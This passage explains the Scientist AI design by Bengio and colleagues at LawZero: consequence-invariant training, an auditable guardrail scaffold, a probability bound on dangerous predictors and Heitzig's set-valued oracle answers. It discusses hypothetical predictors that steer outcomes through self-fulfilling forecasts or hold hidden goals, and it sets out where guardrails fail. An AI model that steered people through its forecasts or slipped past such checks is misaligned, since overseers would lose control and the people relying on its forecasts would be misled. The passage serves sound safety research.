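LawZero, the organisation behind Scientist AI, avoids the problem by never scoring the predictor on the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues describe the design as having four main parts.

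The first is contextualised data, in which software rewrites every record as either a fact or a claim that somebody made. A fact is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. An instrument reading of 48% remaining activity would be a fact. A published statement that a variant kept 80% of its activity would be recorded as a claim that particular authors made in a particular journal in 2021. The model then has to estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why the authors made it.

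A language model trained to continue human text also learns to produce the flattery, ambition and salesmanship in it. Bengio and colleagues want their model to explain such text instead of imitating it, so a question in the factual form should get an estimate of what is true rather than of what an author would probably write. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate. Outside mathematics and measurement, though, nearly all records are claims, so the model would get little direct practice with the factual form. They give reasons why the model should still learn it, but these are assumptions that still need testing. They also specify what the rewriting software must do but don't supply a finished version.

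The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. This starts with a weight on every possible causal account of the world, larger for simpler accounts, then shifts weight towards those that explain the data best. The predictor's loss is zero only if it matches the posterior on every question. A second model, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that bear on a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and people can read the chain of statements.

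Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what a predictor's answers would bring about. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. For example, it can answer "if you announce 60%, how likely is success?", and training compares the answer with the fixed target, regardless of which result would be convenient.

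Bengio and colleagues turn this into a mathematical test. They swap futures that were equally likely beforehand, keep the past unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a counter moves up or down one step at a time, and forecasting that it will probably go up makes an upward move more likely. A predictor that steers the counter towards +5 from both sides fails the test because its mirror image steers towards −5, but one that steers towards 0 passes because its mirror image does the same. The test doesn't catch every kind of steering, and they acknowledge that it is hard to run on a finished system from the outside. They apply the requirement to the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

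The remaining parts control what people see. The scaffold is ordinary code that sends questions to the predictor and releases or withholds the answers according to written rules that people can audit. One of these rules is the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

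The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by about 1.12. They rise by about 0.70 if the probability goes from 1% to 2%. With a limit of 1, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second.

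The guardrail does check consequences, but in code that anyone with access can read. It covers only the harms on its list, so a forecast that ends the enzyme project would pass unless somebody had listed the loss of good research. The design also relies on silence being the safe choice, which isn't true for a laboratory that waits for a forecast before it pays.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

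Training starts from random settings and involves chance, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering.

| Term | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
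|---|---|---|
| Harm | The event that people want to avoid | Designers choose it |
| Safety limit | The largest acceptable rise in log-odds over the whole deployment | Designers choose it |
| R | The share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same loss, at whichever level of loss has the largest share | Nobody can compute it in practice |
| C | The most by which training multiplies that share at any level of loss | Nobody can compute it in practice |

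If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 100% and so would be useless. The proof takes only a few lines once we accept that C is modest, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for expecting C and R to be small.

R should be small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

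Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A predictor might wrongly treat a certain kind of reassurance as harmless. That single error could produce all 10,000 misjudgements, and its probability might be nearer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede that the argument weakens if the loss is insensitive to the errors that matter for harm. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The search is also hardest at losses as low as the trained predictor's, where it matters most, because untrained networks almost never predict that well.

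C should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Such accidents are possible, and Bengio and colleagues propose testing for them by checking whether quantities visible during training, such as gradients, predict which models are dangerous.

The bound also defines danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no hint that a procedure is hazardous, a predictor that allows it doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't show that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, because many answers could each raise the risk by an acceptable amount and together raise it too far. Somebody has to check or assume that this won't happen.

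Bengio and colleagues also leave out honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile questions, several predictors that interact, and agents that use the predictor. They don't rule out someone rigging the data or the starting weights. For readers who doubt that C is small, they offer a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and is then as safe as the posterior. The result doesn't specify how much computation is enough.

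### Reporting every consistent answer

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the scaffold has to select one. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

Heitzig's condition requires more than a true answer. A reader who receives a set of probabilities may act on only part of it, so the set must contain exactly the true probabilities that would result from acting on each part. He proves that a smallest such set always exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the probability that would result if it said nothing, then adds those that would result from acting on each part of the set so far, until nothing new appears.

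The enzyme project gets no funding if the oracle is silent, so the set starts as {0.02}. Announcing 2% also leads to 2%, and the oracle stops there. If the laboratory funded projects by default, silence would lead to 60% and the answer would be {0.60}. This also works for the contamination question, where no single number was correct. Silence leads to 50%, announcing 50% leads to 5%, and announcing 5% leads back to 50%. The answer is {0.05, 0.50}, provided the technician responds to the pair by definitely choosing one of her two procedures.

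This rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it reinforces whatever the laboratory would have done anyway. The director reads {0.02} and ends the enzyme project, as happened with the predictor that minimised its loss.

Heitzig's even-handed variant starts with the chance of success if the assistant stays silent and adds every self-fulfilling forecast, which gives {2%, 60%}. This set is consistent if the laboratory would definitely fund or definitely refuse the project after seeing both numbers. If it would decide by coin toss, the chance of success would be 31%, and the set would have to include that too. Answers can be very wide. In Heitzig's startup example, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%, and the even-handed answer is everything from 10% to 90%.

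For the director, {0.02, 0.60} is better than 2% alone because it shows that the enzyme alone doesn't determine the outcome. The conditional forecast is more informative because it also matches each number to a decision. Set-valued answers are more useful when people can't list the reactions in advance, as with a forecast that thousands of investors will read. A wide range then shows that the outcome depends on how they respond to the forecast.

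### What an indifferent objective leaves open

Training might still produce a predictor with a goal that the objective never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated errors are rare. They also point out that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. If the predictor relies on the Explainer, its reasons appear as statements that must be consistent with each other, so a false conclusion needs false steps that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in words. These points don't help much when a single answer is enough to do harm.

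The consequences of a predictor's answers can also enter later training. Bengio and colleagues let developers record what happened after a predictor's answers and include it in the data for the next one. The next predictor then learns from a world that the earlier one helped to shape, though this doesn't reward the earlier one, whose training is over. Suppose the first predictor gives each of a hundred enzyme projects a 2% chance of success, and 98 of them fail for lack of money. The next predictor can learn why they failed if the records include the lack of money. Otherwise, it will learn that such projects rarely work, and the laboratory will go on losing good projects even though training never selected a forecast for its effect.

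The ban on selecting predictors by the results of their deployment is also hard to keep, since few companies would ignore which version their customers prefer. Keeping the best of eight independently trained versions makes ending up with a dangerous one at most eight times as likely. If each year's versions start from the previous winner, these factors could multiply to as much as about a billion after ten years. That increase would be negligible if the original chance of a dangerous version were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but the limit would be useless if the chance were one in a million.

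Finally, people can build an agent around an indifferent predictor. A short program could query the predictor for how likely the enzyme group is to run each of twenty proposals, then print the likeliest one. This would steer the researchers even if every prediction were honest. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover such systems. Their requirement that scaffolds use written, audited rules does make the problem easier to find than in a model that learned the same preference from researchers' approval, because auditors can read the line of code that ranks proposals by acceptance.

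An objective and an output interface can therefore vary independently. The table gives an example of each combination. The boxed agent belongs in the top right because it is indifferent to the world outside its sealed room but chooses its text to get reward from the operator.

| | Indifferent to how readers react | Directed at outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow interface** | A counterfactual oracle that returns one probability | A funding predictor that returns one probability, with training that rewards it for the results that follow |
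| **Broad interface** | Scientist AI's predictor, which can give a probability and written reasons for almost any statement | An assistant that writes proposals on any subject, with training that rewards it when researchers accept them |
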